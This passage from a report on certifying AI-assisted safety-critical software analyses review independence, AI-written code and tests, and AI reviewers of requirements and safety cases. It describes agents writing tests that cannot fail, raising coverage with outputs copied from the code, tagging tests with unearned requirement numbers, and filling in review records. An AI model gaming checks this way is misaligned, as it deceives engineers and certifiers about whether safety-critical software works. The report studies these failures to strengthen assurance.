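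The principle is hardest to apply when AI does the reviewing. If a model examines 10,000 lines of code and reports no faults, the only way to verify that result fully is to review all 10,000 lines again. The company then saves no work, although the model may still catch errors that the human reviewer misses. To drop the human review, the company would have to qualify the model, and the current guidance does not specify what evidence would be enough.

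## AI that writes requirements, code and tests

A company that uses AI only to write work products can keep its human reviews and does not have to qualify the model. It still has to decide whom to treat as the author, because that determines who may check the work.

### An agent writes a command limiter

In a hypothetical example, a controller moves an actuator, which could turn a valve, a car's steering or a control surface on an aircraft. The approved high-level requirement is that the command to the actuator must stay between −20 and +20 degrees and must not change by more than 1 degree in any 10-millisecond cycle. An engineer gives this requirement to an AI agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, and asks for the low-level requirements, code and unit tests.

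The agent produces this low-level requirement: if the requested angle has changed by more than 1 degree since the last cycle, move the command 1 degree towards it; otherwise, send the requested angle. This is plausible but wrong, because it compares the new request with the previous request instead of with the last command sent. Suppose the request jumps from 0 to 15 degrees and stays there.

| Cycle | Requested angle | Correct command | Command from the agent's code |
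|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 15 |

In cycle 2 the request is no longer changing, so the software sends all 15 degrees at once. The command jumps by 14 degrees, but the limit is 1.

The code implements the low-level requirement correctly. The agent derives its unit tests from the same requirement, so they check for a command of 1 and then 15, and they pass. They can also achieve full MC/DC. A static analyser would probably report nothing, because the code does not misuse the programming language. To find the fault, someone has to compare the low-level requirement with the high-level one, or test the program against the high-level requirement for more than one cycle.

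The agent also adds that the command starts at 0 degrees after a restart, which no high-level requirement mentions. If the computer restarts while the actuator is at 12 degrees, the first command would be a 12-degree jump. Under DO-178C this is a derived requirement, so the system safety team has to see it. An agent may put it in the middle of a list without marking it as an addition, so the reviewer has to look for statements with no source as well as for mistakes in the rest.

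### Who has to check each work product

The table gives the minimum checks for the limiter if nobody has qualified the agent. "Low-level requirements" is DO-178C's term. The nearest equivalent in the other two standards is the design of a software module or unit.

| Work product | Grade | Who checks it | Minimum independence | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level requirements | SIL 3 | A competent verifier | None set for verifiers in the current edition | Verification report |
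| | ASIL D | A reviewer, typically from the project | Normally someone other than the author | Review report |
| | Level A | An engineer who did not develop them | Different person for compliance, accuracy, consistency and algorithms | Software Verification Results |
| Code | SIL 3 | A competent verifier, with static analysis | None set for verifiers | Code review report |
| | ASIL D | A reviewer, typically from the project | Normally someone other than the author | Review report for the software unit |
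| | Level A | An engineer who did not develop the code | Different person for compliance with the low-level requirements | Software Verification Results |
| Unit tests | SIL 3 | A competent verifier | None set for verifiers | Module test report |
| | ASIL D | A reviewer, typically from the project | Normally someone other than the author of the tests | Verification specification and report |
| | Level A | An engineer who did not write the tests | Different people for writing the code and the tests, and for writing and reviewing the tests | Test cases and procedures, results and trace data |

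Assessors are also involved. At SIL 3 they must come from at least a separate department, and at ASIL D they must meet independence grade I3. At Level A, quality assurance staff and the aviation authority are involved too. But these people mostly examine samples and reports, so they may never read the limiter's low-level requirement.

On a literal reading of DO-178C, two engineers could provide the independence that the table requires at Level A. One uses the agent to generate the requirements and code. The other reviews both and writes the tests, which the first engineer can then review. The company saves some writing but still needs the same number of people.

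The records have to be real evidence of these checks. EASA expects applicants to produce all the data associated with the objectives for their software level. *Explicate '78*, the study for the FAA described earlier, states that DO-178C's argument assumes such data are complete and consistent. This assumption is riskier when an agent can fill in a review form as fluently as it writes code. A record that the agent checked its own requirement should not count as a review by a person.

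### The engineer who prompts and edits

The FAA's principle on AI, described earlier, suggests that the engineer who prompts a language model is the developer of its output. DO-178C predates such models and does not settle the question.

There is a reasonable argument for letting the engineer act as the independent verifier anyway. Authors tend to be attached to their own work, but an engineer may feel little attachment to code that a machine wrote in two minutes. If the engineer gave the agent only the approved requirement, word for word, the prompt also did not introduce any misunderstanding by the engineer.

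But engineers rarely give a tool a requirement and accept its first answer. They explain what they want, reject drafts that look wrong and ask for changes. An engineer who thinks that only changes in the request matter would accept the faulty limiter, and might already have rejected a correct draft. The result then reflects the engineer's understanding even if the tool wrote every line. If the same engineer verifies the work, one misreading can affect both the work and its verification, which independence is supposed to prevent.

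An engineer who edits the agent's work is more clearly an author, and of more than the edited lines. Suppose the engineer changes the starting value after a restart from 0 degrees to the actuator's measured position. The function now depends on a position sensor, and the code that the agent wrote may not handle a missing reading. If the engineer counted as the author of the edit and an independent verifier of everything else, nobody would be clearly responsible for how the edit works with the rest.

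A verifier can also become an author by accident. If the second engineer finds the fault in the limiter and tells the agent how to correct it, that engineer is responsible for the correction, just as the first engineer was for the original. Someone else, who could be the first engineer, has to check the new version. Sending defects back to the author avoids the problem, but takes some discipline when the agent could make the change in seconds.

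The safest rule is that anyone who instructs the agent, chooses between its drafts or edits its output counts as an author, and that the independent verifier has done none of these things. The rule adds little work at Level A, where the project needs a second engineer anyway. It matters more where the standards don't require a second engineer. At Level C, for example, the engineer who ran the agent is also allowed to verify the result, and could be the only person who reads it.

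If a company instead qualifies the agent, it has to ask who developed the tool. Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024) concludes that, at TQL-1 and TQL-2, the people who developed a tool should not create the tests that show whether it works in the user's own environment. The paper is informational and doesn't deal with language models. Applying its conclusion to one would probably exclude employees who had trained the model further on the company's code, and perhaps those who had written its standing instructions.

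The project also needs to know which work products came from an agent. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, argues that the project should trace all AI-generated data and track whether someone has reviewed it. Seres works for Astra Labs, which sells software for this purpose, but the advice is still worth following. If a company discovers that one version of a model often confuses requests with commands, it will want to find everything that version wrote.

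DO-178C already has comparable rules for conventional code generators. An FAA guide to the changes in the current edition notes that the development plan should include a generator's options and constraints where applicable. It also notes that changing the generator or its options may change the code, so the project should analyse the effect. It would be sensible to treat a change of model or standing prompt the same way.

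### Why tests from the same agent are weak evidence

On a Level A project, the code and the low-level tests must have different authors. An engineer who has an agent write both breaks this rule, whether the engineer or the agent counts as the author.

If an agent misreads 20 requirements and bases both the code and the tests on its misreadings, the tests would catch none of the 20 resulting faults. A separate tester who repeats one in ten of those misreadings would miss two.

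A second engineer could start a new session and ask the same model to write the tests. That may satisfy the wording of LDRA's summary of DO-248C, which calls for different people or tools. But the model may misread the requirement in the same way twice, so the second engineer should work out the expected results before looking at the model's. For the limiter, the expected results are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 15, which take about a minute to work out by hand.

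Some AI-written tests cannot fail. Seres gives the example of a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test runs the function on a reading of 1,000 and compares the result with an expected value, which it gets by running the same function on the same reading. A coverage tool would still count the code as exercised.

Engineers can expose such a test through mutation testing, which means deliberately putting a fault into the code and checking whether the test fails. Mutation testing would not reveal the problem with the limiter's tests, because they would correctly fail if someone added a fault but would also fail if someone corrected the code.

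Coverage targets can make this problem worse, because an agent can raise coverage by finding a branch that no test reaches, running it, and using whatever the code returns as the expected result. DO-178C requires any test used to establish structural coverage to be traceable to requirements, as the FAA's guide points out. But an agent can easily add a requirement's number to a test it derived from the code, so the reviewer has to check that the expected result follows from the requirement.

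In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski describes a stricter practice. At Level A, his company measures coverage only with tests based on low-level requirements. He rejects counting code that merely runs during startup, which some companies say could account for half the coverage. His practice is a good safeguard against tests that run code without checking what it does. But it makes the coverage result depend on the low-level requirements, and in the limiter's case the agent wrote those too. The project still needs tests that someone has derived from the high-level requirement.

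Tests from the same agent are still useful as extra tests. They can reveal crashes, overflows and simple coding mistakes, and they can show whether a later change has altered the program's behaviour. A failed test is worth investigating whoever wrote it, but a pass on these tests is only weak evidence that the code is correct.

### Coding rules are the easier part

Most published tests of AI-written code for critical systems are easier to run than a review against requirements. One common measure is compliance with coding rules such as MISRA C++, which restrict error-prone features of C++. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (June 2025), Umer gave five free chatbots the same prompt. It asked for popular checksum algorithms, which detect corrupted data, in code that was "100% compliant" with MISRA C++. Umer then checked the programs, each 52 to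 69 lines long, with a static analyser.

| Chatbot | Rule violations | Result of building the program |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | Failed, with two errors |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 18 | Succeeded |
| Microsoft Copilot | 25 | Succeeded, with two warnings |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32 | Succeeded |
| Meta AI | 67 | Succeeded, with three warnings |

None of the programs complied, and the one with the fewest violations did not build. The counts are a poor measure of danger. Of ChatGPT's 18 violations, 12 came from a single line of test data. Only one breach of a required rule was in the checksum algorithms, and ChatGPT corrected it when Umer pointed it out. Across all five programs, 44 of the 155 violations were of one rule, which forbids certain automatic conversions between signed and unsigned numbers.

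The ranking means little because it rests on one prompt and one answer from each chatbot. The models are also well out of date by December 2026, and Umer used the 2008 edition of the rules, which MISRA replaced in 2023. A newer result is more encouraging. The automotive C module described earlier, written by Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, passed every check.

A project does not have to rely on the model to follow the rules. ZVEI recommends running a MISRA checker automatically whenever a programmer submits code. An agent can revise its code until it passes the check. A clean report would be useful, but the faulty limiter could also pass.

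### The AWS and AUMOVIO study

The most informative study of AI-written automotive code is *Generation and Verification* (October 2026), from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the car parts supplier AUMOVIO. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues built a coding assistant for C and C++, compared its output with AUMOVIO's production code and had developers try it on current projects.

The assistant adds three tools to an ordinary AI coding program. "Generate" writes a function, "edit" changes existing code, and "verify" checks code against a set of rules. The agent can use all three, but developers can also run "verify" at any time on any code, including code written by a person. Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that a check the agent can skip is not reliable, and that a model is poor at judging whether its own code needs scrutiny.

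For each function, the team assembled what a programmer would need to know. AUMOVIO's code contains comments with requirement numbers, so the team's software looked up the full text of each requirement and added any linked diagrams and descriptions of related functions. In one abbreviated example, the function must check that an engine's speed is between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute. The team collected more than 6,000 functions and kept 822 of them out of the training data to use in the evaluation, 574 in C and 248 in C++. It left out functions whose documentation was too incomplete to specify what they should do, so the evaluation doesn't cover this common difficulty of real projects.

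The team tested Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Pro, which date from 2024 or 2025 and are considerably older than the study. They tested Qwen with detailed prompts alone, after extra training on AUMOVIO's code, and after the same training with near-duplicate functions removed from that code. The table shows the average number of rule violations per function.

| Source of the code | C, coding rules | C, architecture rules | C++, coding rules | C++, architecture rules |
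|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompts only | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, extra training | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B, training without near-duplicates | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompts only | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Nova Pro, prompts only | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

In C, every model's code had fewer violations than the engineers' code, which was already in production vehicles. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn against concluding that the models wrote safer code, because the checkers only look for patterns in the text of a single function. A typical rule requires a function to check that a pointer, which holds the address of some data, is valid before using it. The models added these checks everywhere. An engineer often leaves one out because another part of the program already ensures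 the pointer is valid, but the checker doesn't examine that part and counts a violation.

Repeating every check also has drawbacks, because each one adds a branch to the program, which takes up memory and makes it harder to establish how long the function can take to run. In a controller that has to respond within 10 milliseconds, these drawbacks could outweigh the benefit of a redundant check.

The models had another advantage because their prompts included the rules that the team used to score the output, with examples of good and bad code. In C++, where the rules depend more on AUMOVIO's own conventions, the engineers had the fewest coding violations. Only the Qwen version trained without near-duplicates had fewer architecture violations than the engineers, by 0.04 per function.

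Zinovyeva and colleagues did not test whether the generated functions worked or met the requirements in the prompts, and they report no results from compiling the functions or running unit tests. A function that accepted engine speeds of up to 60,000 revolutions per minute could have scored perfectly. The results are therefore evidence about style and only weak evidence about safety. The team largely presents them that way, and recommends established code analysers for production use.

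### Nine developers and a two-week pilot

Nine AUMOVIO developers volunteered to use the assistant for two weeks on their own production tasks and then answered a survey. They rated their overall experience 3.89 out of 5 on average. Four used it daily and four rarely, so the average doesn't show how sharply they were divided.

Of the nine developers, one said that the code always followed the rules, five said most of the time, two said sometimes and one said never. This caution seems healthy, given that code from the same kinds of model had scored better than human code on the C checkers. Six of the eight who stated a preference favoured the versions that relied on prompts alone. Some of these versions answered in about 15 to 29 seconds instead of 85 to 94, so the developers may have just disliked waiting.

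In the study by Zinovyeva and colleagues, "verify" received four of ten selections and the other two tools received three each. The researchers emphasise that "verify" was the most used, but the evidence for this is thin, since they regard only large differences as informative. Developers also ran "verify" on code that people had written. This is more interesting, because a checker that helps with both generated and human-written code is useful even to a team that distrusts the generator.

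The team did not record how often developers used each tool, how much they edited the generated code or whether any of it went into a product. All the answers are impressions from developers at one company. The pilot shows that some engineers found the assistant useful, but it can't show whether the assistant reduced or increased the number of faults.

Giving developers their own "verify" button also does not make the check independent under DO-178C. The developer who prompted the agent still checks the code, and the tool applies the same rules the agent used to write it. "Verify" could replace a human check of those rules only if the project qualified it for that purpose, and someone would still have to compare the code with its requirement.

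Zinovyeva and colleagues recognise much of this. They warn that a generator and a checker from the same model family may miss the same defect, and they would keep the two separate if they extended the assistant to write tests. They want qualified engineers to review everything it produces, and they recommend keeping the prompts, the model's identity and the checkers' reports. For the limiter, these records would show whether the engineer or the agent first confused the request with the command.

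### Proposals to automate most of the process

Other researchers want AI to handle the whole path from requirements to code. In *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025), Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues derive a typical workflow from published work and their own project. A language model extracts requirements from documents and turns them into a formal model, which engineers or tools can check before any code exists. A later step generates the code, usually for a simulation first. A human expert normally corrects mistakes, though some newer systems use several AI agents to reduce this work.

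The intermediate formal model is the most useful part for a case like the limiter. An engineer could run it for a few cycles, see the command jump to 15 degrees and correct the requirement before the agent wrote any code. But they would catch the error only if they tried a request that jumps and then stays constant.

*LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) describes a related check by the same group. A language model reads driver-assistance code and describes it as a sequence of events, and conventional software then tests the sequence against rules. In one of three small scenarios, the car accelerates after detecting a pedestrian, which breaks a rule about the order of events. The method is promising for errors in the order of events, but the rules are applied to the model's description of the code, so a mistake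 in the description could hide a mistake in the code.

Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, goes furthest. He proposes a chain of tools for software development under ISO 26262 Part 6 in which AI designs the architecture, writes the code and test cases, and carries out reviews. He classifies every AI tool in the chain and adds conventional checks, such as static analysis and code coverage, to validate their output. Human intervention would be minimal. The design is modular, so a company could replace one AI model with another.

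This applies the method from Slotosch's earlier work on conventional tools, and it is sound if the added checks detect the errors that matter. Static analysis and code coverage would both miss the fault in the limiter, so detecting it depends largely on where people still intervene. A person could catch it by comparing the low-level requirements with the high-level ones, but if they only approved the final reports, they would see a clean analysis, complete coverage and a list of passed tests.

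Slotosch describes the concept as primarily theoretical, without practical implementation experience, and as more of a challenge for AI than a breakthrough. He also has a commercial interest in the subject. *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications*, published by Validas, introduces him as a co-founder and invites readers to book a consultation with him about qualifying their AI tools.

None of these studies and proposals documents a certified product in which an assessor or aviation authority accepted requirements, code or tests written by AI. AUMOVIO's developers came closest because they worked on production projects, but nobody recorded what happened to the code. Such certified products may exist unreported, since a company that verifies all of an agent's output in the usual way has little reason to say so publicly. A published account would be most useful if it included how many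 faults human reviewers found in the agent's work and how many were found later.

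## AI that reviews safety work

When an AI review misses a fault, its report shows no sign of the mistake, whereas a mistake in AI-written code can be found in the code itself. All three standards allow a project to use AI review in addition to its human checks. It is much harder to justify counting an AI review as the required independent check, and for some checks the wording of the standards rules it out.

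### What the wording allows

DO-178C is the most open of the three standards to AI review, because its definition of independence lets a tool achieve equivalence to the human verification activity. That definition apparently dates back at least to DO-178B (1992), since independence is not among the changed glossary terms listed in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). Verification tools at that time checked narrow properties, such as compliance with coding rules, so the definition is weak support for accepting a language model's opinion on whether a requirement is accurate.

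A project that replaced a person's review with a model's would also have to qualify the model, though only at TQL-5 if it claimed credit for that review alone. Even at that level, it would be very hard to demonstrate that the model meets a stated need such as "finds inaccurate requirements".

The other two standards describe the independent checker as a person. Clauses 3.8.10 to 3.8.12 of IEC 61508 Part 4 contain the definitions for assessors, according to Omron, an automation company that reproduces some of IEC's guidance. The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group's *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011) also defines an assessor as a person.

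| Check | Who performs it | Could an AI review count instead? |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C verification with independence | Someone other than the developer, or an equivalent tool | Possibly, for a defined check, if the project qualifies the model |
| IEC 61508 verification | A competent person, with no minimum independence in the current edition | For part of the work, with evidence for the tool and a competent person responsible |
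| IEC 61508 functional safety assessment | An independent person, department or organisation | No |
| ISO 26262 verification | Normally someone other than the author | For part of the work, under the tool rules |
| ISO 26262 confirmation measures | A different person, team or department, depending on the grade | No |

This is a reading of the wording, which neither the regulators nor the standards committees have confirmed for language models.

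### Finding defects and withholding approval

The standards require a separate checker so that someone notices the author's misunderstandings. The best argument for letting a model fill this role is that it might notice them as well as a person would. Human reviewers are not naturally independent either, since Knight and Leveson found that even programmers who never meet make the same mistakes.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that people should keep authority over AI-run software security, but calls this the strongest objection to his argument. He also cites a 2025 contest run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, which prohibited human help. The finalists' systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and 18 real ones that were previously unknown. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, expects the burden of proof to shift.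 Engineers now have to justify using AI on safety cases, but in future they may have to justify not using it.

Suppose a model finds 95% of the faults in a set of requirements and the only available engineer finds 80%. Leaving out the model would be hard to defend. But the model's higher detection rate supports removing the engineer only if the engineer finds almost nothing that the model misses and contributes nothing else.

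An independent human checker contributes more than an AI model does. A model has no training, experience or qualifications in the sense that IEC 61508 uses to judge competence, although good results on realistic reviews would be better evidence of ability than many CVs. A competent assessor must also recognise when a product is unfamiliar and get help, whereas a model may review a machine that barely appears in its training data as fluently as one that appears often. A person also still has to answer for the decision, as the FAA's principle on AI implies.

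A company could automate the withholding of approval by having its release system block any product the model flags, but the company also controls the model. It can reword the prompt, switch to another model or repeat the review until the product is no longer flagged. If a model misses a certain defect in one run out of five, five independent runs have a 67% chance of producing at least one report that omits it. A human assessor, however, can see that a manager is asking the same question again and refuse to sign.

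Ghanem proposes a similar division of labour. Other machines would provide independent checks for the faults they cover, while people would decide what the specification should require, take responsibility for the result and stop the process if necessary. He does not think people need to approve every action to do this. The standards are stricter because they require checks on individual work products.

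### When author and reviewer miss the same fault

Ghanem treats independence as a property of a pair, such as an author and a reviewer, which a project can measure. For a situation x, such as a requirement to implement, let b(x) be the probability that the author makes a certain kind of mistake, and t(x) the probability that the reviewer misses it. If the two act independently within each situation, the average probability that a mistake gets past both is:

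P(escape) = E[b(x) × t(x)] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E means the average over all situations. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both, as in the earlier example of hard inputs.

To measure this, Ghanem divides the reviewer's miss rate on the author's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. Suppose a reviewing model misses 5% of planted mistakes but 25% (5 of 20) of the authoring model's mistakes. The ratio is 5, and five of the authoring model's mistakes get through instead of the one expected from the 5% rate.

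Two companies with separate management and finances can still use the same model, so an organisation chart does not show how much their errors overlap. Choosing models from different vendors may reduce this overlap less than expected, because vendors train on much of the same public code. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has measured whether models from one family fail together when they build, defend and test the same software.

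The closest evidence comes from AI-written programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. On a million random cases, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

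Using different versions still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 when three versions voted. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. By analogy, a second model's review is worth having even if the two models make some of the same errors.

### NVIDIA's requirements reviewer

NVIDIA has designed a tool that uses AI to review requirements but not to write them. Di Miscio and Saracino (2026), in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, describe its use on the software requirements for DriveOS, NVIDIA's operating system for vehicles. They estimate that a project's documents and other artefacts form tens of millions of pairs to compare, and that manual review alone would take tens of thousands of engineering days.

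The tool checks how engineers have broken down requirements and whether those requirements are correct, complete and consistent. Conventional software retrieves a controlled version of the requirements and stores the results, while language models do most of the analysis. The models can flag a requirement but not change it, and an engineer decides what to do.

Di Miscio and Saracino tune the tool to miss few defects, even though it then raises more false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 requirements are faulty, and the tool flags 19 of them along with 10% of the sound ones, engineers have to examine 117 flags, of which 98 are false alarms. This workload is tolerable if each flag takes a few minutes to check, and a missed defect in a car would be much worse.

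Under ISO 26262, Di Miscio and Saracino rate the tool TI2, because it could mask an error, and TD1, because they have high confidence that the project would prevent or detect the tool's mistakes. The expected result is TCL1, which requires no qualification. They add the condition that a project must not use the tool as the sole evidence that its requirements are adequate. The project's claim is that people reviewed the requirements with the tool's help.

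The classification follows if engineers review every requirement as carefully as they would without the tool. But the tool exists because people cannot check everything, and Di Miscio and Saracino list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, among its risks. In an invented example, 1,000 requirements contain 50 defects. The tool flags 45 of the defects, and engineers deal with those correctly. Whether they find the other five depends on how carefully they review the requirements the tool did not flag.

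| Treatment of unflagged requirements | Tool's misses that engineers find | Defects left |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers read them all carefully | 4 of 5 | 1 |
| Engineers read them all, but less carefully | 2 of 5 | 3 |
| Engineers read none of them | 0 of 5 | 5 |

Without the tool, careful engineers who find 80% of defects would miss ten, so relying on the tool could still produce better requirements than the old manual review. But TD1 would no longer be justified. If nobody reads the unflagged requirements and no later check reliably reveals the defects the tool missed, the rating should be TD3, which makes the tool TCL3 and requires the project to qualify it.

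Di Miscio and Saracino also rely on later activities to detect missed defects. These activities are a weak defence against a wrong requirement because every check before validation may pass, as in the airbag example.

A company can test whether TD1 still holds by planting defects that it knows the tool does not flag and counting how many the engineers find. If that number falls, the classification has to change. The test would be more important if NVIDIA carried out its longer-term plan to use AI reviewers to catch errors in AI-generated work products, because a reviewer that works well on human mistakes may miss more of the mistakes that another model makes.

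### A fresh context or a different model

A company with one AI supplier may want to know whether a new session with the same model is independent enough. Sion and April (2026) tested this in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, a study with preregistered main hypotheses. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small Python services and its own tests for them, working from a ten-requirement specification for each service. A separate verifier then wrote more tests, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code.

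In one condition, the verifier was the same model in a fresh context, so it did not see the builder's conversation or tests. In another, the verifier was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sion and April compared the tests using 46 seeded faults, each a small change to a correct reference program. They ran every service five times.

| Service | Seeded faults | Found by builder's own tests | Found by same model, fresh context | Found by other provider's model |
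|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and payments | 14 | 77.1% | 92.9% | 72.9% |
| Room booking | 17 | 84.7% | 100% | 91.8% |
| Equipment loans | 15 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 90.7% |
| All | 46 | 85.1% | 95.4% | 85.1% |

The fresh-context verifier did better than the builder's tests on 11 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34. This difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006 after correction), though the two differed on only 12 faults. Sion and April wrote the documents service themselves, but the difference also appeared in the booking service, whose specification and faults came from a model outside the study.

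Most of the difference came from subtle interactions that the builder had programmed correctly but not tested. For example, the payment service uses a key to prevent a repeated request from charging someone twice. The key should be tied to the user, so that it still works after a new login. The builder's tests never detected a fault that tied the key to the login session instead, or a similar fault in page navigation. Over five runs, the fresh-context verifier detected these two faults 6 times out of a possible 10.

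Starting from the specification also helped verifiers find ambiguities, and those that did so raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. Raising these questions may be as valuable as finding code faults, because a person can answer them before two models guess the same wrong answer.

Some of the improvement may come from extra effort rather than the fresh context. The verifier wrote tests in two rounds, and in the round with access to the code it could add tests for deliberately altered programs that its earlier tests had failed to catch. A verifier that worked only from the specification still found 90.6%, which suggests that a separate reading of the requirements also helps.

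The evidence about changing models is weaker. GPT-5.5 did not outperform the same-model verifier on any fault, but comparing one pair of models cannot separate the effect of a different provider from a difference in ability. GPT-5.5 also used about 70,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run of a service, compared with 126,000 for the Claude verifier.

More importantly, every program the builder delivered was correct, so the study could not test the main danger of using the same model twice, that both sessions misread a requirement in the same way. Ron and colleagues did have faulty programs to compare, and in their experiment diversity reduced failures.

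Sion and April also found a defect in their own test software. It could not run tests written in a common format that supplies several sets of inputs, and counted them as failures even on correct programs. This affected 282 of the 323 verifier tests that had appeared invalid. Rescoring raised detection slightly, to 85.2% for the builder's tests, 96.1% for the fresh context and 87.0% for the other provider's model.

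The defect had a much larger effect on release decisions. An automatic gate based on the fresh-context verifier's raw results would have blocked 14 of 15 correct programs, and 8 of 15 after the correction. Sion and April leave the release decision to a person who can examine disputed tests, which seems necessary when so many correct programs would be blocked. The person may also need to question the test software, since in one run the builder correctly explained why the verifier's tests were failing.

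### Safety cases and hazard analyses

A safety case is harder to review automatically than a program, because it can't be run and experts may disagree about what makes an argument convincing. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review four safety cases against criteria such as clarity and resistance to objections. Using different prompts and five runs, they collected 960 reviews.

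Some comments were useful. In a safety case for an infusion pump, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that nothing supported the claim that the design had dealt with the danger of overdose. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged this too, but it also wrongly flagged the claim about underdose as lacking evidence, apparently because the two claims had the same label. All four models sometimes invented facts or missed problems, including parts that the diagrams explicitly marked as undeveloped.

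The models barely agreed with each other. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. The disagreement may be smaller than these values suggest, because the average ratings were fairly similar and kappa can be low when most ratings are close together. The study supports Yu and colleagues' conclusion that those models needed human reviewers, but it is weak evidence about current models because the ones tested are old by December 2026.

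Human experts are not a firm standard for comparison either. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed two safety experts' ratings of AI-generated objections to safety cases. For a cruise control system, the experts agreed on 42 of 75 ratings of the reasons behind the objections, slightly fewer than chance would predict. Across all comparisons, kappa for two raters, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was at most 0.442.

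Rohlinger and colleagues then trained conventional classifiers to rate the objections, and reached an average F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure with a maximum of 1. The classifiers learned from objections the experts agreed on, which were probably the easier ones. A consistent score would help an assessor sort a long list, but it doesn't show that the top objection is the most dangerous.

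*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a report for NASA, examined whether such uses have a scientific basis. According to Parasoft, a vendor of testing tools, the report cautioned against using language models to draft assurance evidence.

Using AI to suggest hazards is easier to justify, because an engineer can discard a bad suggestion. But the tool can fail in ways that are hard to see in its output. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applies an established hazard analysis method to AI tools that perform that method. It identifies dangers such as citing a nonexistent standard, failing to record which model produced a result and sending out a report with unresolved errors.

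Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse its own design and counted how many of their 29 safety principles appeared in the analysis. A strong pair of models covered 26, and a weaker pair covered 15. A company that switched to cheaper models could therefore get a much less complete analysis from the same tool. They counted the principles by matching text patterns, and they report that an earlier improvement in coverage disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled conditions. A tool's analysis of itself also cannot replace an outside review.

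For cars, *SAFARI* (2026) tests several models on real industrial hazard analyses, including the ratings for severity, exposure and controllability and the resulting ASILs. Good results would support using a model to flag questionable ratings by an engineer, but would not qualify the model as an I3 reviewer.

### How many defects a model has to find

To drop a human check, a project would need evidence that the model rarely misses a defect. If its miss rate is m, the probability that it finds n different defects in a row is (1 − m)^n. By the same reasoning as for failure-free testing, a claim with 95% confidence that m is below 1% requires:

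0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The model therefore has to find 299 defects without a miss.

| Miss rate to rule out | Detections in a row for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the project decides beforehand to allow one miss, it needs 473 defects to support the same claim of a miss rate below 1%. The defects also have to be different from each other. Finding all 46 of Sion and April's faults would show only that the miss rate was below about 6.3%, and running the test five times would not count as testing 230 faults.

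A detection test has to count false alarms as well as misses. A model that flagged every requirement would have no misses, but it would not reduce the amount of human work.

The calculation applies only to defects comparable to those in the test. Engineers usually seed defects by making small changes to correct work, such as replacing "or" with "and". It is harder to seed a plausible misunderstanding of how a machine will behave, or a hazard that nobody thought of. Suppose a reviewing model misses 0.1% of seeded defects but 10% of those that the authoring model makes. It has a 74% chance of finding all 299 seeded defects in a test. The project would then claim a miss rate below 1%, which is less than a tenth of the true rate for the authoring model's defects.

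Real defects from earlier projects are a better test, especially if they come from private records that were not in the model's training data. But these records contain only defects that someone eventually found. The results may also no longer apply if the company changes the reviewing model, its instructions or the model that produces the work.

Running the AI review alongside a full human review provides further evidence. Suppose the engineer finds 40 defects, the model finds 45, and 36 appear on both lists. If their misses were independent, the estimated total would be 40 × 45 / 36, or 50. Together they find 49, so about one would remain. But if the same defects are hard for both, the true total is higher, and the two lists are not enough to estimate by how much.

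## How well people check work, and AI output in particular

All three standards depend on competent people finding the faults in the work they review. Decades of measurements suggest that a careful reviewer often finds only about half of them, and that results vary widely. People may miss more when a machine has already given an answer, and AI tools can now write code much faster than anyone can read it closely.

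### What inspections find

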